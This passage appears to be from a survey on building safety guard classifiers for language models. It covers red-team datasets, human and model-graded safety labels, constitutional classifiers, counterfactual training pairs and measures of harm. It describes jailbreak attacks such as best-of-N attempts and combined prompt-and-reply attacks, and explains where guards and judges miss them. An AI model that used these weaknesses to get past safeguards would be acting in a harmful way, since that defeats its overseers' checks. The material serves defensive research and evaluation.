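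The choice of target model can greatly affect how many successful cases a set of prompts yields. Oathout and colleagues ran 1,849 prompts on six models. The weakest, an open model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them (about 810), while the two best closed models each did so on fewer than 1% (at most 18). Ganguli and colleagues aimed nearly half of their attacks at a single model, so their dataset mainly reflects that model's weaknesses.

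The rules of a red-team exercise influence which attacks people try. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in the company's first bounty campaign against its classifiers, an attack counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Such rules encourage people to look for general weaknesses, which are the most dangerous kind. But a real attacker may need only one answer, and the rules give participants less reason to pursue attacks that get just one.

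Red-team instructions also affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 versions of real red-team instructions and had a language model generate 100 attacks from each. They tried every attack on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as the choice of target model (1.31). Since a language model wrote the attacks, the effect on human red-teamers could be larger or smaller.

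Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-team exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions did not cover. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that practitioners who reuse an existing dataset often inherit its categories of harm and overlook risks outside them.

Many cases can be variants of one idea, especially when a program produces them. Tava trained an attacker against a single defender and rewarded it only for success. To measure variety, he compared the average distance $d_b$ between attacks on the same forbidden request $b$ before and after training:

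$$\text{variety retained} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

Over three runs, the attacker kept only 61–63% of its original variety, while its success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The test used 26 requests, and Tava decided when to stop training after seeing interim results, but variety fell by a similar amount in all three runs. Wallace and colleagues also saw attackers lose variety when they faced one defender. Using many defenders with different weaknesses helped preserve variety, and attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the others.

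Repetition makes a dataset look more informative than it is. Ten thousand rewordings of one attack idea may improve a guard model little more than a few hundred would. Developers can group attacks by idea and limit how many they take from each group, although grouping them by wording will separate some attacks that share an idea.

Training on a case also does not guarantee protection against similar ones. After the first classifiers did well in testing, Anthropic found more attacks whose harm was clear only when the prompt and reply were read together. The classifiers read the two separately, so more training examples could not fully fix the problem, and Anthropic changed the design.

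The usual reply to complaints about bias is that a search for worst cases is not meant to be representative. For accidental failures, the average over real use matters, because a failure does more damage if it happens more often. Attackers choose their inputs, so the system is only as strong as its weakest point:

$$\text{accidental risk} = \sum_x p(x)\,v(x), \qquad \text{attack risk} = \max_{x \in A} v(x),$$

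where $A$ is the set of inputs an attacker could produce. One reliable attack is enough to show that the maximum is high. It may be absent from today's logs and still appear in thousands of conversations next week, once somebody posts it online.

This reply justifies using red-team cases to find and repair weaknesses, but not to estimate how often a system will fail. Even OpenAI's difficult prompts forecast that rate poorly. Failing to find an attack also doesn't prove that a system is safe. The worst failure a red team finds is only a lower bound on the worst one possible, and a stronger red team could always find a worse one.

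## Human safety labels

A guard model can learn to recognize harm from conversations, agent runs and attacks only once they are labeled. People supply many of these labels, which depend on how the developer words the question, the guidelines the labelers follow and how disagreements between them are handled.

### What annotators answer

The simplest label marks an item as safe or unsafe. A guard that treats fraud differently from self-harm also needs a category label, and an item can fit several categories. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 conversations and agent runs from nine earlier datasets. Of its unsafe items, 35% belong to more than one of its 15 categories, so a labeling form that allowed only one would omit the others.

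Safety rating scales can measure different things. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-point scale that mostly records how sure the annotator is: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful and completely harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rates replies from 1 to 5 by how far the model complied with a harmful request, so bomb instructions that would never work can still get a 5. *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had people rate the severity of prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather at one end and one about trafficking children at the other. A developer who converts all three scales to "safe" and "unsafe" and merges the data will mix up confidence, compliance and severity.

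Annotators can also compare two replies and pick the safer one. They don't have to decide where harm begins, but the label doesn't indicate whether either reply is harmful.

### Guidelines and disturbing material

Ferrao and colleagues first had six students label the same 30 prompts, then finalised the guidelines after seeing which cases were ambiguous. Students had to infer the user's goal from the prompt alone, and could flag a prompt for removal if it made no sense or they did not want to label it. Removals, mostly from these flags, came to 11% of the annotations. An opt-out is fair to annotators, but if they skip the most upsetting prompts, the dataset will have too few such prompts. The same flag covered nonsensical and unwanted prompts, so the flags alone cannot show how often students skipped upsetting prompts.

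Annotators do not always follow clear instructions about what to judge. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) showed 637 people AI-generated images along with the prompts behind them, and told them to focus on the image. Many judged the prompt anyway, and some treated a badly drawn face as a sign of harm. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that some annotators labelled a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge only the model's reply.

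Harm ratings also depend on whose harm the question asks about. Wang and colleagues asked annotators how harmful each image was to them personally and how harmful other people would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. Every group gave a higher average rating for other people, but the gap was 0.34 among White annotators and 0.14 among Black annotators. If a form asks only "Is this harmful?", some annotators may answer for themselves and others for the public.

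Disturbing images affected the annotators while they worked. Fear was the emotion they mentioned most, in 233 comments. Comments that expressed moral concern about suffering or about purity, which is closely tied to disgust, were associated with higher harm ratings and less agreement between annotators. Annotators commented on only 17% of the items they rated, so the comments may overrepresent strong reactions.

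The effect of long exposure is less clear. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings. Exposure may have made them more alert to harm, or people who attract abuse may already differ from others. An annotator who reads violent material for weeks could instead become numb to it. A developer can check for such drift by repeating a few early items in an annotator's later work.

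### Why the safer reply may be unsafe

A common way to train on pairs of replies is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred reply to prompt $x$ and $y^-$ is the rejected one. The probability of a reply is $\pi$ under the model in training and $\pi_0$ under the model it started from. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. Training uses only the comparison between the two replies, so it can favour a harmful reply if the alternative was worse.

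In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of paired replies with one marked as preferred, the preferred reply often appears to be unsafe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used GPT-4o-mini to classify both replies in 43,452 pairs, and it classified the preferred reply as unsafe in 82.2% of them. In one pair, the user wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The preferred reply suggests where to hide the plate, and the rejected one only asks whether anything would help.

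In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, "rejected" often means less helpful rather than unsafe. In one pair, the rejected reply refuses to give out Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the preferred reply is "Sure, what's your question?" GPT-4o-mini judged 87.2% of the rejected replies safe.

The published percentages imply this breakdown:

| Replies in the pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
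|---|---|---|
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Preferred safe, other unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Preferred unsafe, other safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs have effectively inverted labels, although Kumar and colleagues describe the dataset's labels that way. In most of the other pairs, both replies are unsafe, which a comparison cannot record. The HH-RLHF figure is also less alarming than it looks, because in most of those pairs both replies are safe and the annotator could choose only on quality.

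The 82% is an estimate by GPT-4o-mini. Two of the researchers labelled 200 other replies without seeing the model's verdicts, and it agreed with the final labels 93% of the time. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful replies that it labelled safe. If it makes the same kind of mistake on PKU-SafeRLHF, the true share is slightly above 82%, but it may not, because the 200 replies came from different prompts and models.

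Developers can avoid the problem by collecting a safe/unsafe label for each reply as well as the comparison. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the preferred reply was safe and the other was unsafe, which left 10,931 of 92,840. A Llama model trained on these pairs with standard DPO gave harmful replies to 24% of test prompts on average, compared with 72% after training on about four times as many pairs from BeaverTails, another public dataset. Label quality may matter more than quantity here. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails labels are noisier, but each figure comes from a single run and the datasets differ in other ways.

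### How often labels change

Ferrao and colleagues had their students relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, the mostly synthetic guard dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. After the researchers reduced the four-point scale to safe or harmful, the students' labels matched GPT-4's on 72.5% of prompts. Labels changed from safe to harmful on 15.2% and from harmful to safe on 12.3%. The mismatch across the whole dataset is probably much lower, because the researchers chose borderline prompts, to which a classifier gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65.

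The students also disagreed with each other. On prompts that several of them labelled, their Cohen's kappa was 0.55. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the students called about half of the prompts harmful, $p_e$ is 0.5 and a kappa of 0.55 means that they agreed about 78% of the time. They therefore agreed with the old labels almost as often as with each other, which makes it hard to treat every mismatch as an error in WildGuardMix. Training on the new labels helped only a little. With the same prompts, replacing the old labels raised a guard's average F1 from 0.800 to 0.811.

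Language models also disagree about safety labels. When Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies from BeaverTails' drugs and weapons category, each pair disagreed on 10–20% of them. The researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if new people relabelled BeaverTails. This estimate extrapolates from models to people and from one category to the whole dataset, so it shows only that the labels could be unstable.

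GuardZoo used human adjudicators only for items on which three models disagreed. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every item, and Mo and colleagues accepted a label only if all three agreed, which happened for 20,133 items. The other 12,327 (38%) went to the adjudicators, who worked from written category definitions and standard examples. The models had to agree on the category as well as on whether the item was safe, so 38% overstates how often they disagreed about safety. The procedure also assumes that the three models rarely make the same mistake, because a wrong label they all agree on enters the dataset without human review.

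### Noise or values

A majority vote works well when annotators disagree because some of them are tired, rushed or confused about the task. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. But people can also disagree about an example they all understand. If 40% of people find a joke harmful, adding annotators makes the majority label more consistently "not harmful", and that label omits the 40% who disagree.

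The other view is that people can disagree about harm because they have different values. PluriHarms was designed to test this. Li and colleagues had 100 people in the United States each rate the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline. Traits such as age, education, politics and personal values explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included. Demographic quotas alone would therefore capture little of the disagreement.

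When GPT-4.1 was given a person's ratings of 100 prompts, its predictions for the other 50 were off by an average of 19.6 points out of 100, compared with 25.4 points when it was given the group's average ratings instead. The disagreement is therefore at least partly consistent within a person, as one would expect if it came from values. Some of the improvement could also come from how people use the scale, such as rarely giving ratings above 70.

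Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed eight safety datasets and grouped raters by country, using a map of cultural values from the World Values Survey. In six of the datasets, raters' cultural background helped predict their ratings even after accounting for the available data on age, gender and ethnicity. The effect was modest on average, reducing the unexplained variation between raters by about 5%.

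They also divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that exactly one group would consider unsafe. For each group $q$, they estimated the probability $H_q$ that most of its members would call the item unsafe, and then calculated

$$S_q = H_q \prod_{q' \neq q} (1 - H_{q'}).$$

An item counts as culturally sensitive if $S_q$ is above 0.5 for one group. In most datasets, about 10% of items met this test. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters in a more traditional group found it harmful, but none of the eight in a more secular group did. With a threshold of 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. The 10% figure probably includes some chance results, because a group needs only three raters. If all three call an item unsafe, the method already gives a 94% probability that most of the group would agree.

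Annotators can disagree for different reasons on different items. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes, each with its own remedy. If annotators misunderstood the task, the developer should improve the instructions and quality checks. If the policy is ambiguous, someone has to clarify it. If values differ, the developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

To find out why raters disagreed, researchers fitted a simple set of rules to each person's labels in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful statement. Experts had labeled these replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Such disagreements may reflect both an ambiguous rule and different values, since anyone who clarifies the rule has to decide whether changing the subject is good enough.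 Most demographic groups also considered some items unsafe that the overall majority did not, and a majority vote would erase those judgments.

### What the model should learn

If disagreement among labelers is noise, the majority label is the natural training target. It is simple and suits questions with a fairly clear answer, such as whether a message contains a stolen password.

If annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer can train on the distribution of their labels. Bielik Guard was trained this way. The resulting guard model estimates what share of people would object to a piece of content, and each product can set its own threshold. A children's app might block anything above 0.1, while a tool for novelists might block only content above 0.7.

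The overall share of raters who object to an item still doesn't show which groups they belong to. With four equally large groups, an item that a quarter of each group objects to gets a target of 0.25, and so does an item that everyone in one group and nobody else objects to. Keeping a separate share for each group preserves the difference, but it requires enough raters in every group. The shares also describe only the people the developer recruited.

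When labels are tied to a written policy, as in the RePolicy training data for agents, labelers judge whether an item breaks a stated rule. They can agree that it does even if they disagree about whether the rule is wise. If they disagree about whether the item breaks the rule, the rule may need rewriting. The people who write the policy make the value judgement instead of the labelers, and others can read the policy and object.

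For a guard that blocks content, policy labels are usually the best main training target, because users and developers need to know which rule applied. The individual votes are still worth keeping because they show which rules people read differently, and the developer can reuse them if the policy changes.

### Graders compared with people

Model graders are much cheaper than people, can label millions of items, and can do well on ordinary material. On 200 replies labelled by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini agreed with their labels 93% of the time, the highest rate of four graders. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer and more capable model, agreed 82% of the time, so a more capable model is not always a better grader for a particular set of instructions.

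Automated judges can do far worse on replies from attacked models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models, obtained through several attack methods and through direct requests for harmful content. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. One judge's scores barely separated the two kinds of reply at any threshold.

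The test was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 replies, of which 9,000 are plain refusals that a judge always gets right. If the judge is right about 55% of the other 1,000, its overall accuracy is still 95.5%. The near-chance result applies to replies like the other 1,000, which determine how successful an attack appears to be. The four judges were also older open models, so newer ones may do better.

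A judge's false alarms can make an attack that tries many times look successful when it isn't. Best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, may try up to 10,000 variations of one request. If all 10,000 replies are harmless and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000, about ten will look like successes.

Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. For some harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. Datasets such as GuardZoo that accept labels when models agree could therefore contain similar errors, although GuardZoo used newer models and includes many examples that aren't attacks.

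Models are also poor substitutes for labellers from particular cultures. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models on predicting which cultural groups would consider an item unsafe. Only one of the three datasets had labels from all four groups, and on that dataset the models did not consistently beat a program that always answers "unsafe". A fine-tuned model was somewhat better at separating culturally sensitive items from ones that every group considered safe, with an F1 of 0.72 compared with 0.67 for labelling everything sensitive. It could therefore help choose which items people should review.

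### Correcting a measured rate

When a grader's error rates are known, a developer can correct the harm rate that it reports. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the grader flags, another name for recall. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it leaves unflagged, or one minus the false-positive rate. The flagged items are a mixture of real harm and false alarms:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate}).$$

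Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to graders, estimating their sensitivity and specificity from a human-labelled calibration set. The grader must do better than random guessing, because otherwise the correction's denominator is zero or negative.

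Suppose that 10 in 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity. It flags nine harmful conversations and about 50 harmless ones, for an observed rate of 59 per 100,000. The formula turns 59 back into 10. But if the developer believes that specificity is 99.95% and is slightly wrong, the result changes drastically:

| Real specificity | Observed per 100,000 | Corrected, assuming 99.95% |
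|---|---|---|
| 99.96% | 49 | −1 |
| 99.95% | 59 | 10 |
| 99.94% | 69 | 21 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-positive rate either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To measure the rate that precisely, the developer would need correct labels for about 190,000 harmless conversations.

An error in specificity matters much less to the correction when the event is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how many add-on packages for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. The classifier flagged 26.1% of them. With 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity, the corrected figure is 26.5%, and an error of one percentage point in specificity would change it by only about one point.

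Low sensitivity causes a different problem, because a grader that misses most failures may report none. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in agents that carry out transactions for customers. If a grader catches one failure in five and flags nothing in 100 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. Checking the denominator is useful for weak graders, but it would not reveal the problem with rare harms. In the example with 10 harmful conversations per 100,000, the denominator is 0.8995, close to its maximum of 1, even though the false-positive rate is five times the rate of harm. The developer also has to compare those two rates.

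A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's. Fiedler studied judges that marked answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5. Applying the error rates measured on one model to both could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. A safety grader could fail in the same way if a new model words its refusals differently, so fresh human labels are needed for each model being compared.

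The human labels in the calibration set contain errors too. Suppose that reviewers catch every harmful conversation but wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 5,000 as harmful. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, 10 of them truly harmful, the reviewers would also mark about 20 harmless ones as harmful. A grader that flags 9 of the 10 harmful conversations and correctly leaves those 20 unflagged would have a measured sensitivity of about 30% instead of 90%. A second reviewer could remove many of these errors by checking every conversation the first marked harmful, which would take little work because there would be only about 30 to check.

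## Synthetic examples written from rules, and counterfactual pairs

In human labelling, people judge existing texts. Developers can also choose the label first and have a language model write a text to fit it. This lets them generate as many examples as they want of harms that are rare or have never happened. But the examples reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them, and they cover only what the people who wrote the rules thought to include.

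### From a list of rules to a guard

The guards that red-teamers attacked in Anthropic's bounty campaigns learned from data of this kind. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), describes how the company made the first generation:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
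2. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests that cover every item on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any refusals that slip through.
3. Programs and models vary the examples by translating them, rephrasing them, changing the instructions around them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
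4. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests, which contractors wrote, and train one classifier to read prompts and another to read replies.
5. They choose the alarm thresholds by running the classifiers on ordinary conversations from WildChat and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

In the last step, they look for the pair of thresholds that catches the most jailbreaks without exceeding three limits on false alarms. Under the strictest limit, the guard can raise the refusal rate on WildChat's multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points above the assistant's own rate.

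In a version that covers only chemical weapons, the forbidden list is short and covers how to obtain, make and use the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted list is much longer and includes the chemistry of soap, cooking and fireworks, as well as topics that share words with the forbidden list, such as purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production. The permitted list was meant to prevent false alarms, but when Sharma and colleagues left it out, the guard also became less robust to attacks. This is probably because a guard that is worse at recognizing harmless chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within the limits on false alarms, and so misses more attacks.

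The reply classifier has to judge a reply while the assistant is still writing it, but each training label applies to a complete reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore label every opening portion of a harmful reply "harmful", including a first sentence that could also begin a harmless one. The classifier learns to estimate, from the text so far, how likely the whole reply is to be harmful.

Including badly made attacks in training data can do more damage than having fewer attacks. Sharma and colleagues advise developers to keep a generated attack only if it gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training, though they did not test all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

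### Why the newer guards flag less traffic

Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then greatly expanded the permitted list, added more kinds of variation and reset the thresholds. With the prototype's rules, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved guard refused about 1.74% of traffic. The narrower guard for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Anthropic said in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant.

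Cunningham and colleagues report that the next generation of the guard flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment, in which the guard reads real traffic but blocks nothing. This figure is not quite comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was a rise in refusals rather than a share of traffic flagged. The newer guard also appears to cover all four kinds of weapon, so the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% may understate the improvement.

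Better data probably explains little of the fall, since the newer classifiers are trained on synthetic examples made in much the same way. Other changes include the exchange, cascade and internal-activity designs that red-teamers tested, and the newer models that the classifiers start from. In the cascade, the first check passes about a tenth of traffic to the second, so its false alarms use some computation but do not block anyone.

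The thresholds may matter more than any of these changes. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a much stricter limit than before. When they rebuilt the older two-classifier design and applied this limit, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the stricter limit could achieve most of the reduction in refusals without the new designs. A stricter limit on false alarms normally lets more attacks through, so a better test of the new designs is how well they resist attack at that low rate. The red-team campaigns gave moderate evidence of an improvement there.

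### Pairs that differ in one detail

Suppose an agent manages a gardening club's files. A member writes "Delete the 2024 seed list", and the agent deletes it. A guard should allow that. If the request is instead "Delete the 2025 seed list" and the agent still deletes the 2024 list, the guard should block the deletion because nobody asked for it.

These two records form a counterfactual pair, differing by one digit that flips the label. Both mention deletion, seed lists and the same tool, so a guard has to compare the request with the action to tell them apart, and learning that deletion is dangerous is not enough.

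The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a share $a$ of the original examples containing some word are harmful. If an editor flips the label of every example without touching that word, a share $1-a$ of the edited examples containing it are harmful. In the combined data the share is

$$\frac{a + (1-a)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If 90% of the original examples that mention deletion were harmful, adding the pairs would bring that down to 50%. Half of the combined set is also harmful, so a mention of deletion alone no longer helps to predict the label.

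Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tested the idea on film reviews. They paid crowdworkers to turn positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa, without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

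A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of new original reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones, not much better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored about 82% on the originals and 92% on the edited reviews. Training on twice as many original reviews instead gave 80.4% on the originals and 59.6% on the edited reviews, so the improvement did not come from more data alone. In simpler classifiers, "horror" had counted as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. The editors had no reason to change these words, so the words stopped predicting the label once the researchers combined the two sets.

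BERT, a larger model already trained on a lot of other text, depended less on such shortcuts. Its accuracy fell only from 87.4% on original reviews to 82.2% on edited ones. Training on pairs still helped it with unfamiliar material, as it scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews after training on pairs and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. Today's guards start from far more capable models and probably need fewer pairs to avoid the crudest shortcuts, but a filter that reacts to "What is protein?" still relies on some of them.

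Writing pairs by hand is slow, at about five minutes per review in this study. Most safety datasets therefore use hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones without matching them word for word. The harmless look-alikes in WildJailbreak, which prevented so many needless refusals, are hard negatives. Looser matching may even help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a model to rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings its rewrites trained a better classifier than people's minimal edits did.

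### Pairs from 74 generators

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard for agents that was trained on generated pairs. The researchers divided security risks into 185 narrow types, such as attempts to extract an agent's hidden instructions. They gave the definition of each type to 74 open language models and asked each model for pairs of similarly worded texts, one risky and one harmless. In a second round, the models used risky texts from the first as starting points. The researchers kept about 1,000 examples per risk type from this round, balanced so that no single model dominated.

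A separate model then labelled every text without relying on the intended label, and the pipeline discarded texts on which the two labels disagreed. After translation into 132 other languages and another round of labelling by a larger model, about 935,000 user requests and 274,000 agent responses remained. Slightly more than half of each group was harmless. The pipeline removed near-duplicates among the risky texts and among the harmless texts, but not across the two, because a risky text and its harmless counterpart are supposed to be nearly identical.

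The largest guard scored an F1 of 97.0 on the researchers' own test of user requests and 91.3 on a test they adapted from five other groups' benchmarks. F1 hides most of the drop because two-thirds of the requests in the second test are risky, so a program that called everything risky would score about 81. The published precision and recall imply that the guard wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless requests in the first test and about a third in the second. The second test comes entirely from agent-security benchmarks, so its harmless requests are probably harder than ordinary ones. Still, training on hundreds of thousands of hard negatives did not prepare the guard well for those written by other groups.

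The researchers also trained the guard on each round of data separately. Its F1 on their own test was 96.7 with the first round, 96.6 with the second and 97.0 with both. On the other test the scores were 90.2, 91.4 and 91.3. Combining the rounds helped this guard slightly at best. The researchers did not train a version on texts from fewer generators or on unpaired texts, so it is unclear from these results whether 74 models were better than five, or whether the pairing helped.

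### Checking labels by debate

A generator asked for a borderline harmless example may write a harmful one. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate to find such mistakes. It starts with one written rule and a few unlabelled examples. A model lists the ways in which cases under the rule can vary, picks one, picks a label and writes an example close to the boundary. An "advocate" then argues for the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges consider the example over at most two rounds, and it enters the training set only if both agree with the label. Otherwise the generator revises it using their objections.

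One rule concerned a customer who sends the same message three times. The generator wrote a supposedly compliant conversation in which the customer asked whether adding bets to a combined wager would increase the payout, whether it would decrease the payout, and whether removing bets would lower it. One judge argued that these were all versions of the same question. The generator dropped the second question, which made the example clearer.

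Mazza and Levi compared guards trained on data with different kinds of checking:

| Checking method | Accuracy on human-labelled test | Accuracy on synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate and revision | 85% | 99% |
| None | 58% | 65% |
| One model criticises and revises its own work | 53% | 65% |

A gain of 27 percentage points is large even for tests of this size, which have at most 200 human-labelled items. But the comparison does not show that debate caused the gain. Two judges voting independently, with no advocate, might remove just as many bad labels with less computation. In one case, a judge first classified an explanation of vaccine ingredients as health advice, then changed its verdict after reading the other arguments. That change seems right, but an advocate that always defends the intended label could also persuade the judges to accept a wrong one.

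The guard did much better on the synthetic test than in the other column, and wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap because a person checked the synthetic test's labels. The guard had become very good at the kind of text this pipeline produces, and less good at text from elsewhere.

### Changing the action instead of the input

The pairs so far differ in the text that a guard reads, and the correct label may or may not differ too. Another kind of counterfactual keeps the situation fixed and changes what the agent does, to examine what would have happened instead.

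An action can be unauthorised and still make little difference to the outcome. Suppose a gardening club's agent deletes the wrong seed list at noon, but an automatic clean-up would have deleted it at one o'clock anyway. A guard should still flag the deletion as unauthorised, even though the club is hardly worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this comparison into a measure. An agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and the outcome is $y$. Let $\bar{a}$ be a default action, $Y_{\bar{a}}$ the outcome it would have produced, and $U$ a number for how good things are for the person affected. The harm is

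$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

The sum covers every outcome that might have happened under the default, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. Outcomes that would have been better for the person count towards harm, while worse ones count separately as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Out of 100 patients, on average:

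| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 people, so a system trained only on survival would score them equally. Compared with no treatment, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20 people whom Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the rise in the survival rate. A developer who wants a system to avoid harm can subtract $\lambda h$ from its score, where $h$ is the expected harm and a larger $\lambda$ makes harm count for more. With any positive $\lambda$, Treatment 1 scores higher. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a method "harm-aware" in much this sense.

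Records of what happened are not enough to calculate this harm, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. The calculation also needs a model of how actions cause outcomes. Simulated agent runs help because a developer can restore the environment to the moment before an action and try another. StepGuard's pipeline does part of this when it writes safe endings for an unsafe run, but its labels come from the plan rather than from comparing outcomes.

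The default action is harder to choose. If the default is no treatment, a doctor who leaves patients untreated causes no harm by definition. If the default is Treatment 1, the same doctor causes an expected harm of 0.3, because 30 of every 100 patients die who would have lived with the treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a negligent doctor. Agents raise the same problem. An assistant that ignores an email about a burst pipe does no harm compared with having no assistant, but considerable harm compared with a competent one.

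*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) defines harm using a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action, partly to separate harming people from failing to help them. Its verdicts also depend on the default, and the paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about which default is right, for example in cases of euthanasia. Richens and colleagues object that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute except in simple cases. Because both approaches still require a value judgement, a developer who labels agent runs by counterfactual harm should record the default with each label, so that someone else can recalculate the label with a different default.

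### Biases of the generator and the rules

A language model asked for 1,000 scam messages tends to write versions of a few typical ones. Developers can add more generators or ask a single generator for more varied examples, and Mazza and Levi have evidence that the second approach helps. They used GPT-5-mini for all the writing and judging. The resulting guard became more accurate as they gave the generator a greater number of specific variations to write about, though the gains shrank each time. More variations also covered more of the test cases.

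Using many models to write examples does not help if all the models that check the labels miss the same errors. In SingGuard's pipeline, 74 models write the examples, but both checkers belong to the Qwen3.5 family, as does the model that the guard starts from. The same two checkers also provide two of the seven votes on each label in the researchers' tests. A mistake common to Qwen models could therefore pass the checks and then count as a correct answer in the test.

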